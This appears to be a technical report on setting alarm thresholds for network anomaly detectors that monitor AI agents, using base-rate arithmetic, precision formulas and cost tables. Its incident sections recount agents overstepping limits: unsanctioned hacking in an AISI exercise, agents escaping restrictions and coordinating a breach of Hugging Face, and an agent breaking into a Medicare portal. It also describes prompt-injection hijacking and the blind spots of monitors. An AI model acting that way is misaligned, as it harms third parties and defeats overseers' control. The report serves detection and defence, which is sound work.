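# Setting alarm thresholds for AI agent network traffic when real incidents are rare

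## What a traffic detector decides and what AI agents send over a network

An anomaly detector for network traffic compares traffic with a model of normal traffic and raises an alarm when the difference exceeds a threshold. Security teams have long used such detectors to find intruders and denial-of-service floods, which are attacks that overwhelm a machine with traffic. A newer use is to monitor AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses an action, software tools carry it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next action. Choosing a threshold for AI agents is hard because real incidents are few and harmless sessions are many, so even a small error rate on harmless sessions produces many false alarms.

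### From traffic to an alarm

A detector first reduces traffic to numbers. It usually starts from flows, each of which is a two-way exchange of packets between one pair of addresses and ports. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, cut each flow into time slices of fixed length and counted the packets and bytes in each slice. An anomaly detector learns from past traffic which values are usual, and gives each new unit of traffic a score that rises with its distance from them. Finally, the detector compares the score with a threshold. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, write this step as a rule that fits any scoring detector: flag the unit x when f(x) ≥ θ, where f(x) is its score and θ is the threshold.

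Suppose an agent's past sessions uploaded 4 MB on average, with a standard deviation of 1 MB, and the detector scores each session by how many standard deviations its upload is above that average. A session that uploads 9 MB scores 5, which raises an alarm if the threshold is 3 but not if it is 6.

A detector gives one verdict for each unit of count, which can be a flow, a time window, a session, or everything one agent does in a day (an agent-day). Each verdict has one of four possible outcomes, which a real test helps to distinguish. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ANT*, recorded the traffic of 3,114 agent runs, including cyberattacks in isolated environments, and tested 13 existing traffic classifiers on 209 runs not used in training. One of the 13, Deep Fingerprinting, is a neural network that other researchers designed to recognise websites from encrypted traffic. It learned from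 examples of both classes, so it is not strictly an anomaly detector, but its verdicts have the same four possible outcomes. The counts below follow by arithmetic from its published rates.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious run | 17 (hits) | 3 (misses) | 20 |
| Harmless run | 2 (false alarms) | 187 (correct passes) | 189 |
| Total | 19 | 190 | 209 |

Five rates come out of this table:

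- The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of all units that are real incidents: 20 of 209, or 9.6%.
- The detection rate, or recall, is the share of real incidents that raise an alarm: 17 of 20, or 85%.
- The false-negative rate is the share of real incidents that raise no alarm: 3 of 20, or 15%. It is always one minus the detection rate.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless units that raise an alarm: 2 of 189, or 1.1%.
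- Precision is the share of alarms that are real: 17 of 19, or 89%.

Precision depends on how common incidents are, because it combines both rows of the table, while the detection rate and the false-positive rate each use only one. The 89% precision was measured on a test set in which almost one run in ten was malicious. The same classifier's precision would be much lower on a live fleet where incidents are far rarer. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is an even worse guide, because a program that never raised an alarm would have been right on 189 of the 209 runs, or 90.4%.

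Each threshold produces a false-positive rate and a detection rate, and this pair is called its operating point. Lowering the threshold usually raises both rates and never lowers either. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots all these pairs, with the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and the detection rate on the vertical axis. It starts in the lower left corner, where the threshold is so high that nothing raises an alarm, and ends in the upper right, where everything does. The area under the curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen incident scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless unit, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Abbasi and colleagues stress that the curve does not depend on the base rate, which makes it useful for comparing detectors but a poor guide to how many alarms will be real.

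Signature detection, an older alternative to anomaly detection, looks for things already on a list, such as a blocked address, a known byte pattern or the name of a program. A signature either matches or doesn't, so there is little to tune, but signature detection misses anything that isn't on the list. An anomaly detector can catch an attack that nobody has catalogued, but it also flags harmless new activity.

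A threshold cannot separate two sessions that receive the same score. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) describe a tool they built to find AI agents that employees run without approval. They define behavioural twins as an agent and an ordinary script that has the same pattern of processes and connections but talks to a non-AI service. A detector that reads only behaviour must give both the same score. The same should be true of a harmless agent session and a bad one whose traffic looks the same, so telling them apart would require further evidence. Canale and Soulis grant that richer features, such as the rhythm of a model's streamed reply, could distinguish some apparent twins.

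### What an agent sends, and who can see it

An agent works in a loop. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop for coding agents. The user makes a request, and the model replies with one or more tool calls. The agent adds the results to the conversation and runs the model again on the longer conversation, repeating these steps until the model returns a final answer.

Most turns of this loop involve a call to a model's interface on the internet. The call may go straight to the model's provider, but Canale and Soulis list other routes, including cloud platforms that resell the model, aggregators that offer many models behind one address, and relays under arbitrary domain names. Tool calls don't always cross the network. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic released in November 2024, and when the agent starts the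 tool server as a local process, the messages pass between two programs on the same machine.

Web fetches do cross the network. *Developer Experience with AI Coding Agents* (2026) found that Claude Code made one request per prompt, Cursor two, Junie three and Cline four, with no change over three trials. In the recordings of Li and colleagues, a page fetch by Claude Code produced name lookups (queries that translate a site's name into an address) and then a download. A web search produced mostly traffic to the model's provider, which does the searching for Claude Code. Agents also install software packages, which they download from a package index. Agents working as a team send messages to one another too. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) covers teams of two to five, in which the number of coordination rounds and the size of the model requests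 varied with the task.

A network sensor captures only part of an agent's activity. The tool-call record contains a different part: which tools the agent called, with what arguments, and what they returned.

| The agent's action | Network sensor | Tool-call record |
|---|---|---|
| Calls a remote model | Address of the provider or relay, packet sizes, timing | Nothing, though a fuller session log adds token counts and visible replies |
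| Searches the web through the provider | More traffic to the provider | The query and the results |
| Fetches a web page | A name lookup and a download from the site | The full web address and the returned text |
| Installs a package | Downloads from a package index | The command and its output |
| Edits a local file or calls a local tool | Nothing | The tool, its arguments and its result |

Encryption hides the content of nearly all the network traffic, and sometimes the destination too. Canale and Soulis point out that unrelated services share the same content-delivery networks, so an address may not identify a service, and that a newer extension called Encrypted Client Hello conceals the server's name. The sensor also cannot identify which program on a machine opened a connection. Even so, a classifier that Zhang and colleagues trained distinguished five kinds of agent behaviour with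 94.1% accuracy using only packet counts and volumes. This shows that a web search and a text conversation leave different traces, but not that a harmful web search differs from a harmless one.

An investigator can answer more questions with tool-call records. Zhu and colleagues report that Claude Code and Codex, two widely used coding agents, keep these records by default, including raw arguments, results and timestamps. But a security team has them only if the agent's software writes them and the team collects them. A home-made agent of a few dozen lines of code may write none.

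Detector research has focused more on agent traces than on network traffic. Abbasi and colleagues found eleven evaluations of detectors on agent traces by September 2026. They searched only for such evaluations, so their count does not show what share of detector research these make up. But a month later, Li and colleagues described theirs as, to their knowledge, the first dataset dedicated to network traffic from agents running on a user's machine. Results from one kind of data may not hold for the other, which affects much of what follows.

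### How agent traffic differs from human traffic

The best figures from live networks are for AI traffic in general. Cisco's *AI Impact on Wide Area Networks* (2026) compared flows between users and AI models with ordinary web flows on service providers' networks. The median AI flow lasted 1,292 milliseconds and ran at 338 kilobits a second, compared with 643 milliseconds and 3,803 kilobits a second for web flows, because a model produces its text one fragment at a time. About 9% of AI flows carried more data up than down, compared with about 0.5% of web flows. These figures include people chatting with a model, so at best they describe an agent's calls to its model, and they don't cover its fetches or downloads.

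Cisco's often-repeated figure is that an agent generates up to 450% more traffic per task than a person. It is based on one laboratory task, in which a research agent gathered public information about a company from 44 web sources and caused 26.8 MB of traffic. The report gives no measurement of a person doing the same job. The figure most likely comes from comparing the 26.8 MB with the 5.9 MB of web content that the agent's search tool retrieved. The total is about 4.5 times that amount, which would be an increase of roughly 350%, not 450%. In a second example, from slides by Cisco (2026), a network-troubleshooting agent makes 261 model requests totaling about 4.5 MB, where people would exchange a few hundred kilobytes. The 4.5 MB is converted from token counts at four bytes per token, not measured from captured traffic. Agents probably do send several times as much traffic as people on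 tasks like these, but two examples from one vendor are not enough to establish how many times as much.

Evidence on burstiness is more limited. Nguyen, Kempiak and colleagues (2026), in *MINT*, measured AI traffic packet by packet and compared it with file downloads and video streaming, which arrives in regular buffer refills. In their one coding example, the agent issued 24 further prompts over 900 seconds after a single human prompt. The traffic mixed bulk downloads, orderly exchanges and, towards the end, highly irregular bursts. They used this case only as a qualitative comparison and left agents out of their traffic model. Li and colleagues also saw bursts near the start of each new step in a run, but they warn that timing in their partly local test environment may differ from real deployments.

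In Li and colleagues' question-answering and scientific-evidence tasks, 57% to 59% of the agents' traffic went to or from the model's provider, and the rest depended on what the agent decided to look up. Neither this team nor Nguyen and colleagues recorded people doing the same tasks, so we don't yet know how much an agent's spread of destinations differs from a person's.

The measurements show how much agents differ from one another. Dividing the totals reported by Li and colleagues gives an average of about 40 flows and 65 MB for a coding run, and about 219 flows and 47 MB for a run that operated a web application or office tools. A detector that counts flows would therefore rank the two kinds of work in the opposite order from one that counts bytes. The variation is even wider in logs of real use. Over 4,265 coding sessions by 43 developers, Zhu and colleagues found a median of 25 tool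 calls, a mean of 101 and a 99th percentile of 1,438.

To make such numbers comparable, this report uses an invented fleet from here on. Its 10,000 agents run 200,000 sessions a day with 40 flows each, or 8 million flows a day. Two sessions a day are bad, and each of those contains four bad flows. All of these figures are assumptions, although the 40 flows per session match the coding runs above. If tool calls per session were distributed as in *TraceLab*, an alarm on every session with more than 1,438 calls would go off about 2,000 times a day, and the great majority of those sessions would be long, ordinary jobs.

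### The events worth an alarm

A hijacked agent follows an attacker's instructions instead of its user's. The attacker plants the instructions in something a tool will return, such as a web page or an email. This method is called indirect prompt injection. The agent may then send money or data where the attacker wants it. The traffic does not have to contain a new address, because a fraudulent payment can go through the payment service the agent uses every day.

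Network monitoring seems best suited to detecting data leaving the organisation, because a large upload is visible even when encrypted. The simplest test is to raise an alarm on every flow that uploads more data than it downloads, but this works poorly for agents. If the flows in Cisco's comparison were all harmless, the test would have a false-positive rate of about 0.5% on web traffic and about 9% on AI traffic.

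A runaway loop, in which an agent repeats calls without making progress, wastes money and can overload the services the agent calls. Volume alone will not identify a loop, because some normal sessions are also long. Repetition is a better sign, and it is easier to see in a record of tool calls than in a series of encrypted flows.

An agent may also go beyond its authorised scope, whether or not anyone has attacked it. Li and colleagues report that scans and injection attempts against a web application leave distinct traces in traffic, while attempts to escape a restricted environment look much like normal coding. Even a distinct trace does not show whether the agent had permission, because a penetration test and an attack can send identical packets. Canale and Soulis make a similar point about unapproved software, where authorisation depends on identity and policy, which behaviour does not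 reveal. A detector for this event therefore needs a statement of what each agent is allowed to reach, as well as a score.

A lower threshold catches more of these events, but it also produces so many false alarms that investigators have more work and struggle to find the real incidents.

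## Estimating how rare the events are and how many alarms will be real

The share of alarms that are real depends on how rare incidents are among the units a detector classifies. To predict it, a team has to choose a unit, estimate how many of those units are bad, and combine that estimate with the detector's two error rates. The arithmetic is short, but the estimate is much harder for AI agents because few organisations have published incident counts, and those counts come from very different settings.

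### The unit of count

The example fleet has two bad sessions a day, but its base rate depends on which unit the team counts.

| Unit of count | Units a day | Bad units a day | Base rate | False alarms a day at a false-positive rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow | 8,000,000 | 8 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 8,000 |
| Session | 200,000 | 2 | 1 in 100,000 | 200 |
| Agent-day | 10,000 | 2 | 1 in 5,000 | 10 |

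The last row assumes that the two bad sessions belong to different agents. All three base rates describe the same day, yet the highest is 200 times the lowest. A false-positive rate of 0.1% produces 8,000 false alarms a day when applied to flows, but only 10 when applied to agent-days.

Security researchers ran into this problem before AI agents existed. In 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran two large evaluations of intrusion detectors on simulated network traffic, sponsored by DARPA, the US military's research agency. DARPA's goal was a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. McHugh (2000), in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, objected that DARPA had never specified what the 0.1% was a share of. The 1998 evaluation scored detectors by session, which he accepted as an approximation, although a session is the wrong unit for a detector that judges single packets. The 1999 evaluation dropped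 the unit and plotted the detection rate against false alarms per day. McHugh pointed out that anyone could change that number by changing the timestamps on the same data. He suspected that the simulated traffic of 1998 averaged only a few tens of kilobits a second. On a connection carrying megabits a second, the same detectors might raise ten to a hundred times as many false alarms a day.

His own rule is that the unit should be whatever body of data the detector uses to decide whether to raise an alarm. A detector that looks for a byte pattern in each packet decides once per packet, so its false-positive rate is a share of harmless packets. A detector that follows a whole exchange decides once per session, so its rate is a share of harmless sessions. Two detectors on the same network can therefore have false-positive rates with different denominators, which are not comparable until they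 are converted to the same unit.

Filtering also changes the false alarm rate. If a sensor discards traffic that the detector would never flag, the detector makes fewer decisions, so the same number of false alarms produces a higher rate. Suppose half of the fleet's flows go to the model's provider and never raise an alarm. Eighty false alarms a day are then 0.001% of all flows, or 0.002% of the flows that could have raised one. McHugh asked whether such filtering was legitimate in a scored evaluation and left the question open. A team setting a threshold can use either figure as long as it states the denominator.

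The number of false alarms per day is still useful because it measures the investigators' workload. McHugh traced the measure to a company that built word-spotting systems in the late 1970s. Its military customer believed that a user could cope with alarms only up to a certain average rate. One of the company's founders told McHugh that this was "a model of the user, not a model of the incoming voice signals." The measure is therefore suitable for planning work on one network with a known volume of traffic, but it can't be applied to another network.

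### Published counts for AI agents

The largest published count comes from OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the monitor covered tens of millions of trajectories in five months. A trajectory is the full record of an agent's run, including its messages, tool calls and written reasoning. About 1,000 conversations raised an alarm of moderate severity. No real conversation raised one at the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming.

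The monitor is a language model that reads transcripts, so its error rates don't apply to a detector that uses only network traffic. The base rate depends on the agents and their work, not on the detector, so a low base rate in OpenAI's coding sessions would be some evidence of a low one in similar sessions elsewhere.

If the monitor reviewed 30 million trajectories (an assumption, since OpenAI gave only "tens of millions"), 1,000 alarms are an alarm rate of 1 in 30,000. It is tempting to use that as the base rate. But an alarm rate mixes real incidents with false alarms and leaves out the incidents that the monitor missed. If p is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, then

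alarm rate = pd + (1 − p)f

The alarm rate is the share of units that are bad and raise an alarm plus the share that are harmless and raise one anyway. An alarm rate of 1 in 30,000 is consistent with a base rate of zero if every alarm was false, or with a base rate of 1 in 3,000 if every alarm was real and the monitor caught only one incident in ten. The base rate can therefore be higher or lower than the alarm rate.

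Red-teaming makes the figure still harder to use. Many of the 1,000 alarms came from tests in which OpenAI staff tried to provoke bad behaviour. These alarms were correct, but their number depends on how much testing the staff did. A better estimate would take the alarms that investigators confirmed, leave out the planted cases, and divide the rest by the number of trajectories. The result would be pd, so the team would still have to divide by the detection rate to get p.

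The absence of any alarm at the highest level seems easier to interpret. Suppose each trajectory has the same chance p of containing such an incident, independently of the others. The probability of seeing none in n trajectories is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the largest value that still leaves a 5% chance of seeing none:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. At this level of confidence, 100 sessions without an incident rule out only base rates above 3%, while 30 million would rule out any base rate above 1 in 10 million. The example fleet would need 300,000 clean sessions, or a day and a half of traffic, to show that its base rate was below 1 in 100,000.

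This bound assumes that the monitor detects every incident. If it detects each one with probability d, the chance of n trajectories without an alarm is (1 − pd)^n, and the bound becomes 3/(nd). The bound doubles if the monitor catches half of all incidents and grows a hundredfold if it catches 1%. If the monitor cannot detect some kind of incident, trajectories without an alarm put no limit on the base rate for that kind. OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot yet confidently measure its monitor's false-negative rate on open-ended real traffic. The bound of 1 in 10 million therefore applies only to incidents that the monitor would have rated at the highest level, and the share of all such incidents that these represent is unknown.

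OpenAI has one partial check on misses, since its monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. By the rule of three, if employees had made 30 reports and the monitor had flagged them all, it could still miss up to about 10% of such cases. Employees also report only what they notice, which probably leaves out the incidents that are hardest for a monitor to catch.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful. Thousands of sessions may share one model, one system prompt and one set of tools, so a fault in any of these can affect every session that shares it. If 30 million trajectories came from 3,000 distinct combinations of model, prompt and task, and each combination either always misbehaved or never did, the effective n would be 3,000 and the bound would be 1 in 1,000. The true effective n is presumably between 3,000 and 30 million. The base rate can also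 change whenever a company deploys a new model, in which case old sessions no longer count towards n.

By October 2026, OpenAI's monitoring had expanded to cover all of its frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, as well as internal use of its coding agent, Codex, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. An alarm count from this wider system is not comparable with the one from March, because training runs and evaluations put agents under different pressures from everyday coding. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists tests on recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current traffic and red-teaming as the company's ways of evaluating the monitor. Estimating d requires such work, but a detection rate on simulated attacks will match the real one only if the simulations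 resemble real incidents.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models before their release, found a much higher rate. In July 2026 it ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* says that agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of the runs. That is 8.2%, or about 8,200 times the example fleet's base rate per session. This rate is probably far too high for agents doing office work. The task was to break into a simulated network, and the institute had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without exceeding its scope. AISI states that it cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

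Even within this exercise, the rate varied by model. AISI's counts imply that unsanctioned actions occurred in 9 of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 (21%) and 1 of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). The other five models had none in their 44 combined runs, but by the rule of three, that result is still compatible with a rate of nearly 7%. The runs also weren't fully independent, because one agent left messages and accounts on the code-sharing site GitHub that later agents found and used.

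The AISI case also shows how much an alarm count can miss. General security monitoring raised one alarm, when data left a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff then reviewed all 122 runs and found the other cases, bringing the total to 10 bad runs and 19 unsanctioned actions. Most of the actions belonged to a single line of activity by one agent.

Counting became harder still with the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the breach could be counted as one event, about 700 agents or more than 17,000 actions. OpenAI agents taking part in a security evaluation escaped their restrictions and broke into Hugging Face's servers. An independent review by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found that 1,200 agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 of them went on to join the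 attack, according to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*. Hugging Face's own analysis covered more than 17,000 actions by the attacker, as SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* reported.

The breach counts as one event when estimating how often such breaches will happen, because the agents were working together and their decisions were not independent. A detector that classifies each agent separately, however, had about 700 chances to raise an alarm.

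An average base rate describes the example fleet well if bad agent-days are spread evenly over the year, but badly if they are concentrated in one attack. Two bad agent-days every day add up to 730 a year, and one attack by 700 agents on a single day adds up to 700. Both give a base rate of about 1 in 5,000 per agent-day, so a formula that takes only the base rate as input gives nearly the same precision for both over the year. But with the single attack, every alarm on the other 364 days is false, and hundreds of alarms come on the day of the attack.

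A count of incidents can also be too low because some have not been found yet. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, up to 54 days later, after retrospectively reviewing "billions" of evaluation and training runs. OpenAI notified the Australian agency on 10 September. The government's own systems had not detected the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

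A count made in July would have missed this incident. Because incidents can take up to eight weeks to come to light, the absence of known incidents in the last eight weeks is weak evidence, and a careful analyst would either exclude those weeks or expect to revise their count upwards. The billions of runs can't be used as a denominator because a search that large may well have missed other incidents.

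So no published count gives a base rate that a security team could copy. A team could read a random sample of its own sessions, but this works poorly for rare events. At the fleet's base rate, a sample of 1,000 sessions has a 99% chance of containing no incident, and finding none would show only that the base rate is below 0.3%. The reasonable course is to pick a range, perhaps from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 per session for the example fleet, and see how much the results change across it.

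### From the base rate to precision

Suppose one person in 10,000 has a disease, and a test for it is right 99% of the time, both for people who have the disease and for people who don't. Among 10,000 people, the test will probably flag the one sick person, along with about 100 healthy ones. A person who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Many people guess close to 99%, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) used this example to explain why intrusion detectors with impressive test results could still be useless in practice.

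The same reasoning gives a formula for precision. Of all units, a share pd are bad and raise an alarm, and a share (1 − p)f are harmless and raise one. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of both:

precision = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

This is Bayes' theorem applied to an alarm. Axelsson calls the result the Bayesian detection rate.

For his main case he imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations and a couple of dozen users. It produces 1,000,000 audit records a day, which are log entries of what programs and users did. Two intrusions occur each day and each affects 10 records, an average that he took from an earlier study of the traces that intrusions left in system logs. The base rate is then 20 in 1,000,000, or 0.00002. Assume a perfect detection rate and a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000:

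precision = 0.00002 × 1 / (0.00002 × 1 + 0.99998 × 0.00001) ≈ 0.67

Axelsson puts precision, the share of alarms that are real, at 66%. With a more realistic detection rate of 0.70, it falls to 58%. Raising the false-positive rate tenfold, to 1 in 10,000, lowers precision to 17% even with perfect detection. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, precision is about 2%. Because harmless units outnumber bad ones by 50,000 to one, a small absolute change in the false-positive rate affects precision more than a large change in the detection rate.

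Axelsson sometimes treats 10 records as one "event", which gives 100,000 events a day, two of them bad. The base rate stays at 0.00002 because he assumes that all 10 records of an intrusion fall into the same event. Precision at a given pair of error rates therefore stays the same, but a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 produces one false alarm a day instead of 10. In the example fleet, however, only four of the 40 flows in a bad session are bad, so moving from flows to sessions raises the base rate tenfold.

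Bayes' theorem is easier to use with odds, which are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. Dividing the share of real alarms by the share of false ones gives

odds that an alarm is real = p/(1 − p) × d/f

The first factor is the odds of an incident before the alarm. An alarm multiplies those odds by the second factor, d/f, which is the likelihood ratio: how many times more likely an alarm is from a bad unit than from a harmless one.

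A detector that judges sessions in the example fleet might have a detection rate of 0.70 and a false-positive rate of 0.0004. Its likelihood ratio is 0.70/0.0004, or 1,750, so an alarm multiplies the odds of an incident by 1,750. But those odds start at 1 to 99,999, so an alarm raises them only to about 1 to 57. On an average day, the detector raises 1.4 true alarms and 80 false ones, which gives it a precision of 1.7%.

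Rearranging the formula gives the false-positive rate that a chosen precision t requires:

f = d × p/(1 − p) × (1 − t)/t

For half of the fleet's alarms to be real, the last factor is 1 and f has to be about 0.000007, or 1.4 false alarms a day, which is 1/57 of the detector's false alarm rate of 0.0004. A team that accepts one real alarm in ten can allow a rate of 0.000063, or about 13 false alarms a day. A team that wants nine in ten to be real needs a rate of 0.00000078, or about one false alarm every six days. The precision investigators need depends on how many alarms they can handle and how much time and money each one takes.

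Deep Fingerprinting, the website classifier that caught 17 of 20 malicious agent runs and wrongly flagged 2 of 189 harmless ones, is far from these rates. With the same error rates on the example fleet, it would raise about 2,100 false alarms and 1.7 true ones a day, so roughly one alarm in 1,250 would be real. A test with 189 harmless runs is also too small to show that any detector is good enough. By the rule of three, even zero false alarms in 189 runs would be compatible with a false-positive rate of 1.6%. Demonstrating a rate below 0.000007 takes about 430,000 harmless sessions without a false alarm, which is more than two days of the fleet's entire traffic.

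The detectors of the 1990s had similar trouble. Axelsson compared published results with his target of 0.70 detection at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000. All the anomaly detectors in his first group had false-positive rates at least ten times too high. Several systems missed the target by a factor of 10 to 1,000, so only about one alarm in ten, or one in 1,000 in the worst cases, would have been real. A few came close, including the best performer in the DARPA evaluation and a detector that learned normal sequences of system calls. Axelsson cautioned that these results might not generalise to other networks.

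A wrong estimate of the base rate affects precision much more than it affects the number of alarms. In the table, the fleet's detection rate stays at 0.70 and its false-positive rate stays at 0.0004.

| Base rate per session | Bad sessions a day | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 20 | 14 | 80 | 15% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 1.4 | 80 | 1.7% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 80 | 0.17% |

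Precision varies by a factor of almost 90 across the range, while the number of false alarms stays at 80. If incidents are rare and a team has measured the false-positive rate on its own traffic, it can therefore predict its workload without knowing its base rate, but not what share of the alarms will be real.

Growth in traffic makes the requirement stricter. McHugh considered a network with a million units a day, between one and five detected intrusions, and a limit of 100 alarms a day. The false-positive rate has to be 0.0095% or less, about a tenth of DARPA's goal. If traffic doubles and the number of intrusions doesn't, the rate has to halve. Axelsson expected computers to produce more and more audit data and doubted that intrusions would increase as fast. This is less certain for AI agents. Adding agents adds harmless sessions, but each new agent can also go wrong, so incidents may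 grow in proportion to traffic, or faster if agents copy one another's behaviour.

A session that raises no alarm is almost certainly harmless, even with a poor detector. The example detector misses 0.6 bad sessions a day among the nearly 200,000 that raise no alarm, or 3 in a million. A detector that never raised an alarm would miss 2 a day, or 10 in a million. With either detector, more than 99.99% of the sessions that raise no alarm are harmless, so that figure is useless for comparing them.

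### Attacks that give several chances of detection

Axelsson's calculation assumes that an intrusion affects a single event, which the detector either flags or misses. He concedes that this assumption is weaker for a masquerader, an intruder using a stolen identity, who might leave traces in far more records. He defends it for more immediate attacks, often over a network, where there is no time to observe the intruder beforehand. McHugh mentions a related criticism that selecting packets by protocol before the analysis greatly reduces the number of decisions, so a higher false-positive rate becomes tolerable. He does not entirely reject this point, and takes it as a further reason to decide on the unit of analysis.

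AI agents fit both descriptions. A single fraudulent payment may take one flow, while the unsanctioned activity in AISI's exercise went on for up to four days. When an attack produces k bad units and the detector catches each with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of at least one alarm is

1 − (1 − q)^k

A bad session in the example fleet has four bad flows. A detector that catches only 26% of bad flows will therefore flag at least one flow in 70% of bad sessions.

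Harmless sessions also have more chances to raise a false alarm, because each has 40 flows. To keep the share of harmless sessions with any alarm at 0.000007, the false-positive rate per flow must be 40 times lower, about 0.00000018. An attack spread over several flows is easier to catch, but the limit on false alarms is still 1.4 a day.

A team gains more by combining the evidence from several flows. Suppose the detector raises an alarm only when it has flagged at least two flows in the same session. A session of 40 flows contains 780 pairs, so if false flags are independent of one another, the chance of two in a harmless session is about 780 × f². Setting this equal to 0.000007 gives a false-positive rate per flow of about 0.000095, more than 500 times the rate allowed under the one-flag rule. In exchange, the detector has to catch 51% of bad flows instead of 26% to reach the same 70% of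 bad sessions, which would be an excellent trade for many detectors.

False flags are unlikely to be independent. A harmless agent that starts an unusual job, such as copying a large archive to a new storage service, may produce many odd flows in a row. At a false-positive rate of 0.000095 per flow, about 760 harmless sessions a day get a first false flag. If flags were independent, fewer than two of these sessions would get a second. If one in ten does, the two-flag rule produces 76 false alarms a day, almost as many as the detector that judged whole sessions and had a precision of 1.7%. The value of requiring a second flag therefore depends on how often unusual but harmless sessions produce two, which a team can measure on its own traffic without any real incidents.

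The two-flag rule will also always miss an agent that sends out stolen data in one upload, because the detector has only one flow to flag.

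## Putting a cost on false alarms and on misses

At the example detector's precision of 1.7%, analysts investigate about 57 false alarms for every real incident. Whether that is too many depends on how much an investigation costs and how much damage it prevents, so a team needs to estimate the cost of a false alarm and of a miss before it can choose a threshold.

### The cost table and the break-even probability

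Suppose that in the example fleet, an analyst who costs $100 an hour takes 15 minutes to investigate an alarm, so each alarm costs $25. Suppose also that a bad session costs $500,000 if nobody stops it. In the table, c is the cost of an investigation, D is the damage from a missed incident, and R is the damage an incident has already done by the time an analyst stops it.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
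| Incident | c + R | D |
| Harmless session | c | 0 |

Multiplying each cost by how often it occurs gives the expected cost of a day with N sessions, where p is again the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate:

daily cost = N × [pd(c + R) + p(1 − d)D + (1 − p)fc]

If alarms come before any damage, R is zero. The example detector, with a detection rate of 0.70 and a false-positive rate of 0.0004, then costs the fleet about $2,000 a day in investigations and $300,000 in misses. With no detector, the two bad sessions would cost $1,000,000.

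The same costs show which sessions deserve an investigation. Suppose the evidence gives a session a probability q of being bad. Investigating it costs c + qR on average, and ignoring it costs qD. Investigating is cheaper when

q > c / (D − R)

D − R is the loss averted. For the fleet, the break-even probability is $25 divided by $500,000, or 1 in 20,000. An average session has a probability of 1 in 100,000, so any evidence that makes an incident more than five times as likely justifies a look. (On a ROC curve, this factor of five corresponds to a slope.)

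The example detector's precision of 1.7% is about 340 times the break-even probability of 1 in 20,000, so its alarms are well worth reading on average. But a team can't use that average to decide how far to lower the threshold, because each reduction adds sessions that are less suspicious than those already flagged. Lowering it is worthwhile as long as the added sessions have more than a 1 in 20,000 chance of being real incidents.

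This rule also limits how many alarms can be worth reading. The fleet has two bad sessions a day, so the probabilities of being bad, added up over all of a day's sessions, total 2. If every investigated session has a probability of at least 1 in 20,000, there can be at most 40,000 of them a day.

The loss estimate looks too high. Two bad sessions a day at $500,000 each would cost $365 million a year, and few companies would keep running such a fleet. The $500,000 is more plausibly the cost of a bad session that goes very wrong, but the formula needs the average over all bad sessions, including those that do no harm. If one bad session in 100 costs $500,000 and the rest cost nothing, the average is $5,000.

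| Average loss from a missed session | Break-even probability | Most alarms a day that could be worth reading |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 1 in 200 | 400 |
| $50,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 4,000 |
| $500,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 40,000 |

### Damage, response and operation

Assigning the same cost to every miss is crude, because a network scan does less harm than a stolen administrator account. *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response* (Lee, Fan and colleagues, 2002) splits the cost of intrusion detection into three parts. Damage cost is the harm an attack does if nobody stops it. Response cost is the cost of acting on an alarm, including staff time and downtime for repairs. Operational cost is the computing needed to analyse the traffic.

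They used relative points, because they thought attempts to express every cost in dollars usually mislead. Their base values for the attacks in the simulated DARPA traffic of 1998 were:

| Attack | Damage | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining administrator access | 100 | 40 to 60 |
| Gaining user access from outside | 50 | 20 to 40 |
| Denial of service | 30 | 10 to 15 |
| Probing the network | 2 | 5 to 7 |

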